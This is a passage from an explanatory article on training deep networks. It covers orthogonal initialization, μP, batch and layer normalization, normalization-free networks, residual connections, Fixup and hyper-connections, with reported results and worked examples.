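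An orthogonal matrix avoids this. It only rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves their lengths, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Saxe and his co-authors tested random orthogonal weights on MNIST, in networks of up to 100 layers with no activation function, and chose the best learning rate separately for each depth. The number of training steps grew with depth for scaled random weights but stayed level for orthogonal weights, where it was indistinguishable from the number needed with layer-wise pre-training. If linear networks are a guide, pre-training may have helped earlier networks partly by giving them nearly orthogonal weights. The advantage of orthogonal over scaled random weights was modest at around six layers, a typical depth for large applications then.

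*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on extremely deep convolutional networks with tanh and no normalization layers or residual connections. A 4,000-layer network with carefully scaled random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal weights of the same variance, it passed 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 60 or more, although recognizing MNIST's handwritten digits doesn't require 4,000 layers.

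On the photographs of CIFAR-10, the deeper orthogonal networks fitted the training data perfectly but did worse on new images. Xiao and colleagues suspected that each layer was averaging neighbouring positions and gradually blurring the picture. They changed the starting filters so that only the central weight was nonzero, which lets each position pass straight through. A 10,000-layer network then reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and networks from 1,250 to 10,000 layers needed about the same number of passes. (Each pass through the deepest still costs about eight times as much as through the shallowest.)

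A 50-layer network reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10. It worked on higher-resolution images than the very deep networks, which had to shrink theirs early to save computation, so depth does not explain the whole gap. Still, Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably make a network better at its task, as well as easier to train. Their method also depends on tanh, which is close to a straight line near zero. A ReLU layer blocks the signal at about half its units whatever the weights are. Later schemes such as Fixup kept the residual connections and used starting weights to replace only the normalization.

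### Keeping the updates in proportion

All these rules describe a network before its first update, but the effect of updates scales differently with the network's width. Starting weights are random, so their contributions to a sum of n terms largely cancel, and the sum grows only like √n. Updates line up with the inputs that produced them, so their contributions add, and the sum grows like n.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, illustrates this with a network that has one input x, n hidden units without an activation function, and one output. The first-layer weights have a typical size of 1 and the second-layer weights 1/√n, as the fan-in rule requires. One step of SGD adds θ times the matching first-layer weight to each second-layer weight. This alone changes the output by θx times the sum of the n squared first-layer weights, or about θxn, so the change grows in proportion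 to the number of hidden units. Dividing the learning rate by n would prevent this, but the first layer would then hardly learn, because its updates are already small.

Yang and Hu had proved the general point in 2020. In the usual setup, the largest safe learning rate falls in proportion to 1/width, and in the limit of infinite width the hidden layers learn no new features and keep those they started with. Their remedy, maximal update parametrization (μP), gives each kind of layer its own scaling, so that every layer changes as much as it can without the activations growing with width:

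| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² |
| SGD learning rate, multiplied by | fan-out | 1 | 1/fan-in |
| Adam learning rate, multiplied by | 1 | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in |

The rule in the Adam row holds because Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A hidden unit with n inputs gets n aligned changes, each about the size of the learning rate, so the rate has to fall as 1/n to keep their sum constant. Transformers also need a change to the scaling inside the attention calculation.

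Under μP, the best learning rate stays about the same as a network gets wider, so researchers can find it on a small model and copy it to a large one. In ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

In a translation experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, μP mainly made the search for good settings more reliable. The experiment compared two searches with the same computing budget. One tried 5 settings directly on the full model, and the other tried 64 on a version a quarter as wide, then used μP to transfer the best to the full model. Each search was repeated 25 times. The median scores were close, at 35.33 with μP and 35.00 with direct tuning, but the worst quarter of searches ended at or below 35.27 with μP and 33.62 with direct tuning. Copying settings from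 the small model without μP made training diverge.

The best-known result is harder to interpret. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run, and the resulting model roughly matched a published GPT-3 model twice its size. However, they later discovered that their retrained baseline used a different form of attention. It also ran at lower numerical precision, so an unknown part of the improvement over the baseline came from these differences.

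Recent work supports μP within limits. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives what it calls the first formal proof, for networks with several layers, that the best learning rate settles at a constant as width grows. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) points out that the proof covers linear networks. For the video model *Summer-22B* (2026), the best rate carried over from 30 million to 1 billion weights, but the setup also constrained the size of the weights and gave the middle transformer layers a tenth of the usual rate. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for physics calculations, reports a clear instability when the rate was copied to large networks.

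Part of the difficulty may be the length of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that the transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero. *Tensor Programs V* had already listed weight decay among the settings that do not carry over from a small model to a large one.

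## Batch normalization and layer normalization

Well-chosen starting weights give the signal the right size only before the first update. That size can drift as training changes the weights, so normalization layers correct it at every step.

### The batch normalization algorithm

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, normalized each unit separately, across the examples in a mini-batch. Suppose a batch has m examples, for which a unit's weighted sums are x₁ to xₘ. Before applying the activation function, the computer takes four steps:

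1. Find the mean, μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ)/m.
2. Find the variance, σ², which is the average of (xᵢ − μ)².
3. Normalize each value: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero.
4. Scale and shift the result: yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β, where γ and β are numbers that the network learns for each unit.

If a batch of four examples has weighted sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5. The squared deviations are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24. The normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the network has learned γ = 2 and β = 1, the activation function receives −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68.

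The fourth step keeps normalization from limiting what the network can compute. Without it, a sigmoid would receive mostly inputs near zero, where it is nearly a straight line. With γ = 2.24 and β = 5, the unit would get its original values back. In a convolutional network, each filter has one mean and one variance, computed over every position in every image of the batch, so 32 images with 28 × 28 positions give 25,088 values for each filter.

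Backpropagation has to pass through the mean and variance as well. Earlier methods for centring activations often left this out, and Ioffe and Szegedy explain what goes wrong. An update raises the constant that a unit adds to its sum, and the normalization subtracts it again. The loss stays the same, so the next update raises the constant further, and it grows without limit. In their first experiments, models blew up in this way. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to yᵢ, the full chain rule gives (ignoring ε)

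slope for xᵢ = (γ/σ) × (gᵢ − average of g − x̂ᵢ × average of gx̂)

The two subtractions remove the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch all the values together, changes that the normalization would cancel anyway.

At test time there may be only one example, so the network uses averages collected during training. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual running-average rule:

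new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × batch value

With α = 0.1, a batch mean of 5 moves an old average of 4 to 4.1. Ioffe and Szegedy also multiply the variance by m/(m − 1), because the variance of a small batch tends to be lower than that of the whole data set. For the batch above, this raises the variance from 5 to 6.67.

### Small batches and sequences

The network therefore computes something slightly different at test time. In the example, a weighted sum of 8 became 1.34 during training, but it becomes 1.16 at test time with a stored mean of 5 and variance of 6.67.

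The gap widens as batches shrink. With two examples, the normalized values are always −1 and 1, whether the sums are 2 and 8 or 4.9 and 5.1, so the unit's output shows only which sum was larger. With one example, the sum equals its own mean, so the unit outputs β for every input. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) pointed out that the method cannot work with a batch size of 1. The problem with small batches matters for large models, which may leave memory for only a few examples at a time.

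Each example's output also depends on the rest of the batch. If the 8 in the example were changed to 80, the output for the first value, 2, would change from −1.34 to −0.64. Ioffe and Szegedy found that the resulting randomness reduced overfitting, which let them drop another method used to prevent it. But *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) lists several drawbacks. Results are hard to reproduce exactly on different hardware, code that splits a batch across machines often contains subtle errors, and in some tasks the batch leaks information about the answer.

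Sequences cause another problem for batch normalization. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) note in *Layer Normalization* that the summed inputs to a recurrent network's units change from one time step to the next, so batch normalization seems to need separate averages for each step. If the longest training sequence had 100 steps, there would be no averages for step 101.

### Fourteen times fewer steps

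Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier with 13.6 million weights, trained on ImageNet. They counted the training steps each network needed to match the original's best accuracy of 72.2%:

| Network | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
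| The same with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| The same with 5 times the learning rate and sigmoids | never | 69.8% |

The well-known claim of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. The third row also included other changes, such as lowering the learning rate six times faster, shuffling the examples more thoroughly, distorting the images less and relaxing the measures against overfitting.

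Batch normalization made the higher learning rate possible, since the original network's weights overflowed at five times its usual rate. Less of the remaining improvement can be credited to it, because better shuffling alone improved accuracy by about one point, and Ioffe and Szegedy did not report trying that on the original network. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore probably between 2.3 and 14, before accounting for the extra compute needed to normalize at each step.

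The last row shows that normalization also made it possible to train a sigmoid network. The sigmoid version never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories without normalization, which brought it within about three points of the ReLU version.

Ioffe and Szegedy also reported a record ImageNet error of 4.9%, with five guesses allowed per image. The previous best was 4.94%, from He and colleagues' work on starting weights. The record came from averaging the predictions of six networks over many crops of each image. A single network given one crop had an error of 7.82%.

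### Internal covariate shift and the noise experiment

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization helps because it reduces internal covariate shift. By this they meant that updates to early layers keep changing the inputs of later ones, which must constantly readjust. To illustrate it, they trained a small sigmoid network on MNIST and tracked the inputs to one typical unit in its last hidden layer. With batch normalization, the inputs were much more stable and the network learned faster. The experiment could not show that the more stable inputs caused the faster learning.

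*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps training by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 with random noise added after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and its distribution changed at every step, so the inputs to later layers were less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the network without normalization. The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all.

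This is strong evidence that batch normalization can help without stable inputs, but it does not prove that shifting inputs are harmless in general. Each normalization layer removes much of the shift that the layer before it introduced, so the noise could not build up with depth as it could in the unnormalized network. Artificial noise may also differ from the gradual drift that real updates cause.

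Santurkar and colleagues then measured the shift in another way. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. If normalization reduced the shift, it should have made the two gradients more similar, but they were about as similar as without it, and sometimes less. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, the gradients hardly changed without normalization. With normalization, the two gradients were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained much better.

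"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so a gradient stays accurate over a longer step. In its experiments, moving along the gradient from a given point changed the gradient far less with normalization, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training. The paper also proves that adding one normalization layer tightens a bound on the gradient's size, but the proof covers only one layer at one moment in training. The measurements show that smoothness accompanies faster training, but they do not isolate it as the cause.

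"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tested versions that replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These versions allowed larger shifts in layer inputs than no normalization at all, but they smoothed the loss and trained about as well as batch normalization. This supports the paper's argument that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss rather than by reducing those shifts.

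### Learning rates and the length of the weights

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed most of batch normalization's benefit to larger learning rates. With batch normalization, their 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and the network took about 2,400 passes and was still less accurate.

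They then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001 for the same 2,400 passes, and it did no better than the unnormalized one. At 0.003, its accuracy fell in between. So in this network, normalization helped little unless the learning rate also rose.

Large steps were safe only with normalization. Bjorck and colleagues examined the updates that made unnormalized networks fail and found that activations grew from layer to layer until the loss exploded. Batch normalization prevents this by resetting the size of the activations at every layer. Resetting it only once, after the last block, allowed learning rates up to 0.03 and an accuracy of 90.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from normalizing every layer. Without normalization, the untrained network also predicted the same class for almost every image, so different images pushed the weights in the same direction and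 made the first gradients very large.

The comparison probably overstates what normalization is worth, because the unnormalized network used Xavier initialization, which was not designed for ReLUs or residual connections. Bjorck and colleagues cite an initialization scheme that allowed training without batch normalization, with a fairly small loss of performance.

A third explanation starts from the fact that doubling all of a unit's weights leaves its normalized values unchanged, because its sums, their mean and their standard deviation all double too. The loss therefore depends only on the direction of the unit's weight vector (its list of weights), not on its length. The gradient is at right angles to this vector, so each step of plain SGD makes the vector longer. Ioffe and Szegedy showed that the gradient also shrinks as the vector grows, halving when the length doubles.

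Together, these effects correct a learning rate that is too high. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and the first step has length 10. The step turns the vector by 84 degrees and stretches it to a length of about 10. If the slope of the loss is otherwise unchanged, the next gradient is a tenth as large and the vector is ten times as long, so the second step turns it by less than 6 degrees. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proves that with this automatic adjustment, the gradient's size falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

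This also complicates Bjorck and colleagues' comparison. Two networks with the same learning rate do not take equally large effective steps if only one is normalized, because the normalized network's steps also depend on the length of its weights. Inception may be an example, since batch normalization more than halved the number of training steps it needed at the same stated learning rate.

### Exploding gradients without residual connections

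Ioffe and Szegedy had also guessed that batch normalization might keep the gradient about the same size from layer to layer. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that in very wide, fully connected networks without residual connections, the gradient at the start of training instead grows exponentially with depth, whatever the starting weights.

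Normalization makes gradients grow as they pass back through a deep ReLU network. The normalized sums have a variance of 1, and the ReLU turns them into outputs with a mean square of 0.5. The square of the outputs' mean is 0.16, so their variance is 0.34. The next normalization layer subtracts the mean and divides by the square root of 0.34, which multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.34 on the way back. Inactive units halve the squared gradient, so the overall factor is 0.5/0.34, or about 1.47 per layer. The gradient itself grows by 21% per layer, or about 14,000-fold over fifty layers.

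In the paper's experiments, networks with more than about fifty layers failed to train on MNIST at any batch size. Networks of ten to fifty layers did train, even though their gradients exploded at first. The first update greatly increased the norm of the weights with the largest gradients, which shrank their later gradients, as in the example above.

This does not contradict Bjorck and colleagues, who studied residual networks. Brock and colleagues explain that batch normalization in these networks makes each block's output small compared with the signal that bypasses the block, which keeps gradients well behaved early in training. Very deep networks therefore benefited from batch normalization and residual connections together, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

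### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The original explanation remains common in teaching. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still say that normalization helps because it stops the inputs of later layers from shifting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the explanation that normalization makes the loss smoother, but calls the two complementary. The original explanation may survive partly because internal covariate shift has no precise definition, as Bjorck and colleagues noted, which makes it hard to refute.

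Researchers have continued to propose explanations. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalization controls a network's capacity. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes a smaller claim, also made by Santurkar and colleagues, that batch normalization gives training a better starting point.

The best-supported conclusion is that batch normalization mainly makes larger steps safe, at least in image networks. Smoother losses, controlled activations and automatic step sizes may be partly different descriptions of this effect, and none of these experiments separates them completely. In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, for instance, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) derived the largest safe learning rate from how much normalization flattens the loss, and their experiments supported the prediction.

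### Layer normalization and language models

Layer normalization applies the same arithmetic but takes the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example. If a layer of four units has weighted sums of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for one example, the normalized values are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, but no other example affects them. Each unit still has its own γ and β. The calculation is the same in training and at test time, and it works with a batch size of 1.

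Ba and colleagues tested layer normalization mainly on recurrent networks. With it, a model that matched images with captions reached its best validation result in 60% of the usual time, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. A model that drew handwritten digits learned almost twice as fast, though its final score was nearly the same. In early tests on convolutional networks, layer normalization worked better than no normalization but worse than batch normalization. Ba and colleagues suggested that units near the edge of an image are rarely active, so they should not share a mean and variance with the rest of the layer.

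*Machine Learning* (2025) describes compromises for images, such as group normalization, which divides a layer's filters into groups and normalizes each group within a single image. These compromises also don't depend on the batch.

Layer normalization suited language models better than batch normalization did. Sentences vary in length, which makes batch averages unreliable, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) points out. A language model also generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often for a single user. Batch statistics might also leak information about the words the model is learning to predict. Brock and colleagues say that concern about such leaks led researchers to use other kinds of normalization in language models.

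In February 2017, *On the Origin of Deep Learning* judged layer normalization less influential than batch normalization. The transformer appeared four months later with layer normalization throughout, and its success made the method standard in language models. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that subtracting the mean may, as a side effect, suppress the drift towards negative weights caused by activation functions with positive average outputs.

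### Networks without normalization

Brock and colleagues set out to replace batch normalization in residual image networks by reproducing its benefits one at a time. They scaled the input to each block by a size they calculated in advance instead of measuring it from the data. They also rescaled each unit's weights to a fixed mean and spread, so that ReLU outputs would not push the average activation away from zero. Their networks therefore normalize the weights instead of the activations.

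With extra measures against overfitting, such networks had already matched batch-normalized ones at a batch size of 1,024, but they did worse at 4,096 and above. Brock and colleagues fixed this by limiting each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights. If the fraction is 0.01 and the weights have size 2, a gradient of size 0.1 shrinks to 0.02. In their tests, networks trained this way were at least as accurate as batch-normalized ones at large batch sizes.

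They then designed a new family of networks, NFNets. One of them matched the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a leading batch-normalized network, and trained up to 8.7 times faster. The largest reached 86.5%, a record for networks trained without extra data. After pre-training on 300 million labelled images, the best reached 89.2%. The factor of 8.7 does not measure how much batch normalization slows training, because the designers of EfficientNet had minimized arithmetic operations, whereas Brock and colleagues designed for training speed on real hardware. The results show that image networks can reach the highest accuracy without batch normalization if several other adjustments replace its effects.

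Transformers may be able to work without layer normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that layer normalization in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve, much like tanh. They replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, tanh(αx), where α is a learned number. The full form, given in *SCALAR* (2025), keeps the usual scale and shift. With α = 0.5, tanh(αx) turns inputs of 0.2, 2 and 20 into 0.10, 0.76 and 1.00. It keeps small values roughly in proportion and squashes extreme ones without computing a mean or variance.

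Zhu and colleagues report that transformers with Dynamic Tanh matched or exceeded normalized ones on image and language tasks, mostly without retuning. If this holds up, the useful part of layer normalization may be that it limits extreme values. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a search for a better function than tanh, which led to erf(αx + s), another S-shaped function with a learned shift s. It reports better results than layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences, and attributes the gains mainly to better performance on new data, not to a closer fit to the training data.

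There appears to be no published test of either function at the scale of today's largest language models, but a small experiment suggests that removing the final normalization layer might cause trouble. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removed normalization from small transformers as they trained on simple stories. Training went almost as before with only the final normalization layer left. Removing that layer too made the model's output scores grow rapidly, unless an extra term in the loss limited their size. Bjorck and colleagues had found something similar in image networks, where a single normalization layer at the end gave most of the benefit.

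## Residual connections

By 2015, ReLUs, scaled starting weights and batch normalization let networks with dozens of layers start training, but beyond a certain depth, extra layers made them worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had a higher error on new images. Overfitting was not the cause, because its error on the training images was also higher.

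The result was surprising because a deeper network can copy a shallower one. Extending the trained 20-layer network with 36 layers that output exactly what they receive would not change its training error. A 56-layer solution at least that good therefore existed, but SGD did not find it. Kaiming He and his colleagues called this the degradation problem. They saw it again on ImageNet with 18 and 34 layers, and training for three times as long did not fix it.

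"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" argued that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why deep plain networks trained poorly. The networks used batch normalization, which kept the forward signal from vanishing, and their measured gradients had healthy sizes. The paper's guess was that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and it left the reason for later work.

### Adding the input to the output

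Their remedy was to add each block's input x to its output:

y = x + F(x)

The branch F is usually two or three layers, and the path that carries x around it is called the shortcut. The branch only has to learn a correction to x. If a block should leave x unchanged, the branch's weights can shrink to zero, which is easier than training several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation.

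In the backward pass, a plain layer multiplies the gradient by F′(x), and a residual layer multiplies it by 1 + F′(x). Suppose every layer has a slope of 0.1:

| Network | Factor per layer | Factor over 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Residual | 1.1 | 117 |
| Residual, each branch multiplied by 1/50 | 1.002 | 1.1 |

The addition stops the gradient from vanishing but makes it grow. If each branch had a slope of 1, every block would double the gradient, and 50 blocks would multiply it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A very deep residual network therefore also needs something to keep its branches small.

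### From 34 layers to 1,001

He and colleagues compared plain and residual networks with the same number of weights on ImageNet:

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% error | 27.88% error |
| 34 | 28.54% error | 25.03% error |

At 18 layers, the shortcuts only sped up the early part of training. At 34 layers, they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points. A residual network with 152 layers had an error of 4.49% when allowed five guesses per image, and it used fewer arithmetic operations than VGG. Averaging the predictions of six residual networks lowered this error to 3.57%, which won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

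On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the residual version averaged 6.61%. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers, which had an error below 0.1% on the training images but 7.93% on new ones. They blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and only 50,000 training images.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), by the same team, tested changes to the shortcut. Halving the signal on every shortcut of the 110-layer network made training fail. Over the network's 54 blocks, the repeated halving shrinks the direct signal to less than 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size. Learned gates on both paths, as in the slightly earlier highway networks, gave an error of 8.70% at best. Putting a learned layer on each shortcut gave 12.22%. Such a layer could have learned to pass its input through unchanged, so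 the network could have matched the original, but training did not find that solution.

The original design applied a ReLU after each addition, which cut off negative values and obstructed the shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues moved the ReLU and the batch normalization into the branch, leaving the shortcut clear throughout the network. The change reduced the error only from 6.61% to 6.37% at 110 layers, but from 7.61% to 4.92% at 1,001 layers. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) confirms that the original design degrades at such depths, with a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164. The paper's revised design kept improving up to 3,002 layers.

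### Short paths

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) argued that these networks are less deep than they look. At each block, the signal can go through the branch or around it, so n blocks create 2ⁿ paths. In the example above, multiplying out (1 + 0.1)⁵⁰ gives one term per path. The 230,300 paths through exactly four branches contribute 23 of the total 117, while the 126 trillion paths through exactly 25 branches contribute about 10⁻¹¹.

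Veit and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained network with 54 blocks. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the paths. Deleting a single block from this network hardly affected its accuracy, unless it was one of the few that reduce the size of the image. Deleting any layer from a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance.

They then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each mini-batch, so that it learned almost entirely from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. But switching off blocks at random may also reduce overfitting, which could have hidden some harm from losing the long paths. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports a more direct test, with several parallel branches in each block. A 14-layer network built this way had an error of 6.42%, about the same as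 a 110-layer residual network with equally many weights. An 8-layer one had an error of 7.37%, so some depth was still necessary.

Short paths explain how a gradient can get through hundreds of layers, but not why the plain networks of 2015 performed worse as layers were added, even though their gradients were a healthy size.

### Shattered gradients and rough loss surfaces

A gradient can have the right size and still be useless. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examines how similar the gradients for two different inputs are before training starts. In a plain ReLU network, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and only half of those also respond to a second input. The correlation between the two gradients therefore halves at every layer. After 50 layers it is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the gradients look like random noise, so they mostly cancel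 when SGD averages them over a mini-batch.

A shortcut passes on the part of the gradient that both inputs share. The correlation between the two inputs' gradients then falls by a quarter per layer instead of a half, which still leaves less than one millionth of it after 50 layers. If the branches also use batch normalization, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and is about 0.14 after 50 layers.

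Balduzzi and colleagues tested this explanation with plain networks that start out as linear functions, whose gradient is the same for every input. Each unit outputs both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), and the starting weights on the two outputs are opposite, so they sum to a multiple of z. On CIFAR-10, these networks did about as well as residual ones at depths of up to 198 layers. An ordinary ReLU network with 198 layers scored below 40%, worse than a linear model. The result supports the explanation, but the new networks also had orthogonal starting weights and the others did not, which may explain part of the difference.

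Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, plotted how a trained network's loss changed as they moved its weights in two random directions. They scaled the directions to match the size of each filter, since otherwise a network with large weights would look smoother than an equivalent one with small weights. As plain networks got deeper, the surface changed from nearly bowl-shaped to chaotic, and shortcuts prevented this change. The plots cover only two directions out of hundreds of thousands, and only the region where training ended, so they are better evidence that deep plain networks are hard to train than of why they are.

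### How batch normalization shrinks the branches

The worked example needed small branches, which batch normalization provides. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) calculates how much it shrinks them. With the usual starting weights for ReLUs, an unnormalized branch outputs a signal with the same variance as its input, so adding it to the shortcut doubles the variance at every block.

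Batch normalization inside the branch keeps the variance of its output at about 1. The variance on the shortcut therefore rises by 1 per block instead of doubling, and reaches about 50 at the fiftieth block. That block's branch contributes 1/51 of the variance of the sum. Its signal is √50, or about 7, times smaller than that of an unnormalized branch. The factor was 50 in the example because all the slopes had the same sign, whereas random branches partly cancel.

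De and Smith checked this by removing normalization and multiplying each branch by a learned number α, a method they named SkipInit. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Layers | Batch normalization | α starts at 0 | α starts at 1 | Each block's output divided by √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 94.2% | fails | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 94.3% | fails | fails |

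Dividing by √2 keeps the signal's variance constant, yet the deepest network still failed, so the shortcut must also outweigh the branch. Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis supports this conclusion, because under this division the correlation between gradients still falls by a quarter per layer.

De and Smith also disputed Bjorck and colleagues' claim that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. In a 16-layer residual network trained with small mini-batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalization, and well below the largest stable rate, but the normalized network was more accurate. Larger learning rates helped only with large batches.

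### Fixup

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had already replaced normalization in *Fixup Initialization*, mostly by changing the starting weights. They reasoned that one step of SGD changes every branch and that these changes push the network's output in similar directions, so each of the L branches should supply only about 1/L of the total change.

Fixup has three rules:

1. Start the last layer of every branch, and the layer that gives the final answer, at zero.
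2. Multiply the usual starting weights of the other layers in each branch by L^(−1/(2m − 2)), where m is the number of layers in a branch. With 50 branches of two layers, the factor is 0.14.
3. Add one learned multiplier to each branch, and a learned constant before each layer and activation function.

Residual networks with 10,000 layers performed as well as networks with batch normalization after one pass through CIFAR-10, but training them further would have taken too much compute. Zhang and colleagues, who trained them, considered the second rule essential. De and Smith found that either the first or the second rule was enough in the networks they tried, since both shrink the residual branches.

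De and Smith also compared the methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. At a batch size of 256, accuracy was 75.0% with batch normalization, 74.8% with Fixup and 74.9% with SkipInit. At 4,096, it was 74.9%, 73.0% and 70.8%. Careful starting weights can replace batch normalization in residual networks at ordinary batch sizes, but networks that rely on them are less accurate at very large ones. Extra measures against overfitting closed most of Fixup's gap.

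### Hyper-connections

Transformers have a shortcut around every layer, so each layer adds its output to a running total. *FLUID* (2026) describes a trade-off in where to put layer normalization. Normalizing inside the layer's branch, before the addition, keeps gradients stable but makes neighbouring layers produce very similar results, which wastes depth. Normalizing after the addition keeps the layers distinct but risks vanishing gradients.

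Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, tried to escape this choice by letting the network learn the strength of its connections. They replaced the single running total with n parallel ones, called streams:

new streams = A × streams + b × F(weighted sum of the streams)

The matrix A mixes the streams, and b sets how much of the layer's output each stream receives. The network learns both, along with the weights in the sum. The ByteDance team reported significant improvements over residual connections in language models. However, the extra streams require moving more data in and out of memory. *Frac-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this memory traffic by splitting the hidden state into parts instead of widening it, and keeps some of the benefit.

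Hyper-connections also bring back the problem of 1991, because the shortcut now multiplies the signal by a learned matrix A instead of by 1. Fifty layers multiply it by fifty such matrices, whose product can grow or shrink without limit. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every entry of A to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to 1. According to *KromHC* (2026), mHC enforces this by making all the entries positive and then dividing the rows and columns by their sums for 20 rounds.

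For example, A might keep 90% of each of two streams and exchange the other 10%. Streams with values 3 and 1 would become 2.8 and 1.2, which still add up to 4. Any product of such matrices satisfies the same constraints, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal at any depth. With a single stream, A is the number 1, which gives an ordinary residual connection.

Trained networks seem to make little use of this mixing. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the learned matrices end up close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. This may be partly because mixing makes the streams more alike (in the example, the difference between them shrinks from 2 to 1.6). Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that one stream tends to carry most of the signal. Starting the streams with different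 values reduced this imbalance and improved performance.

### Attention residuals

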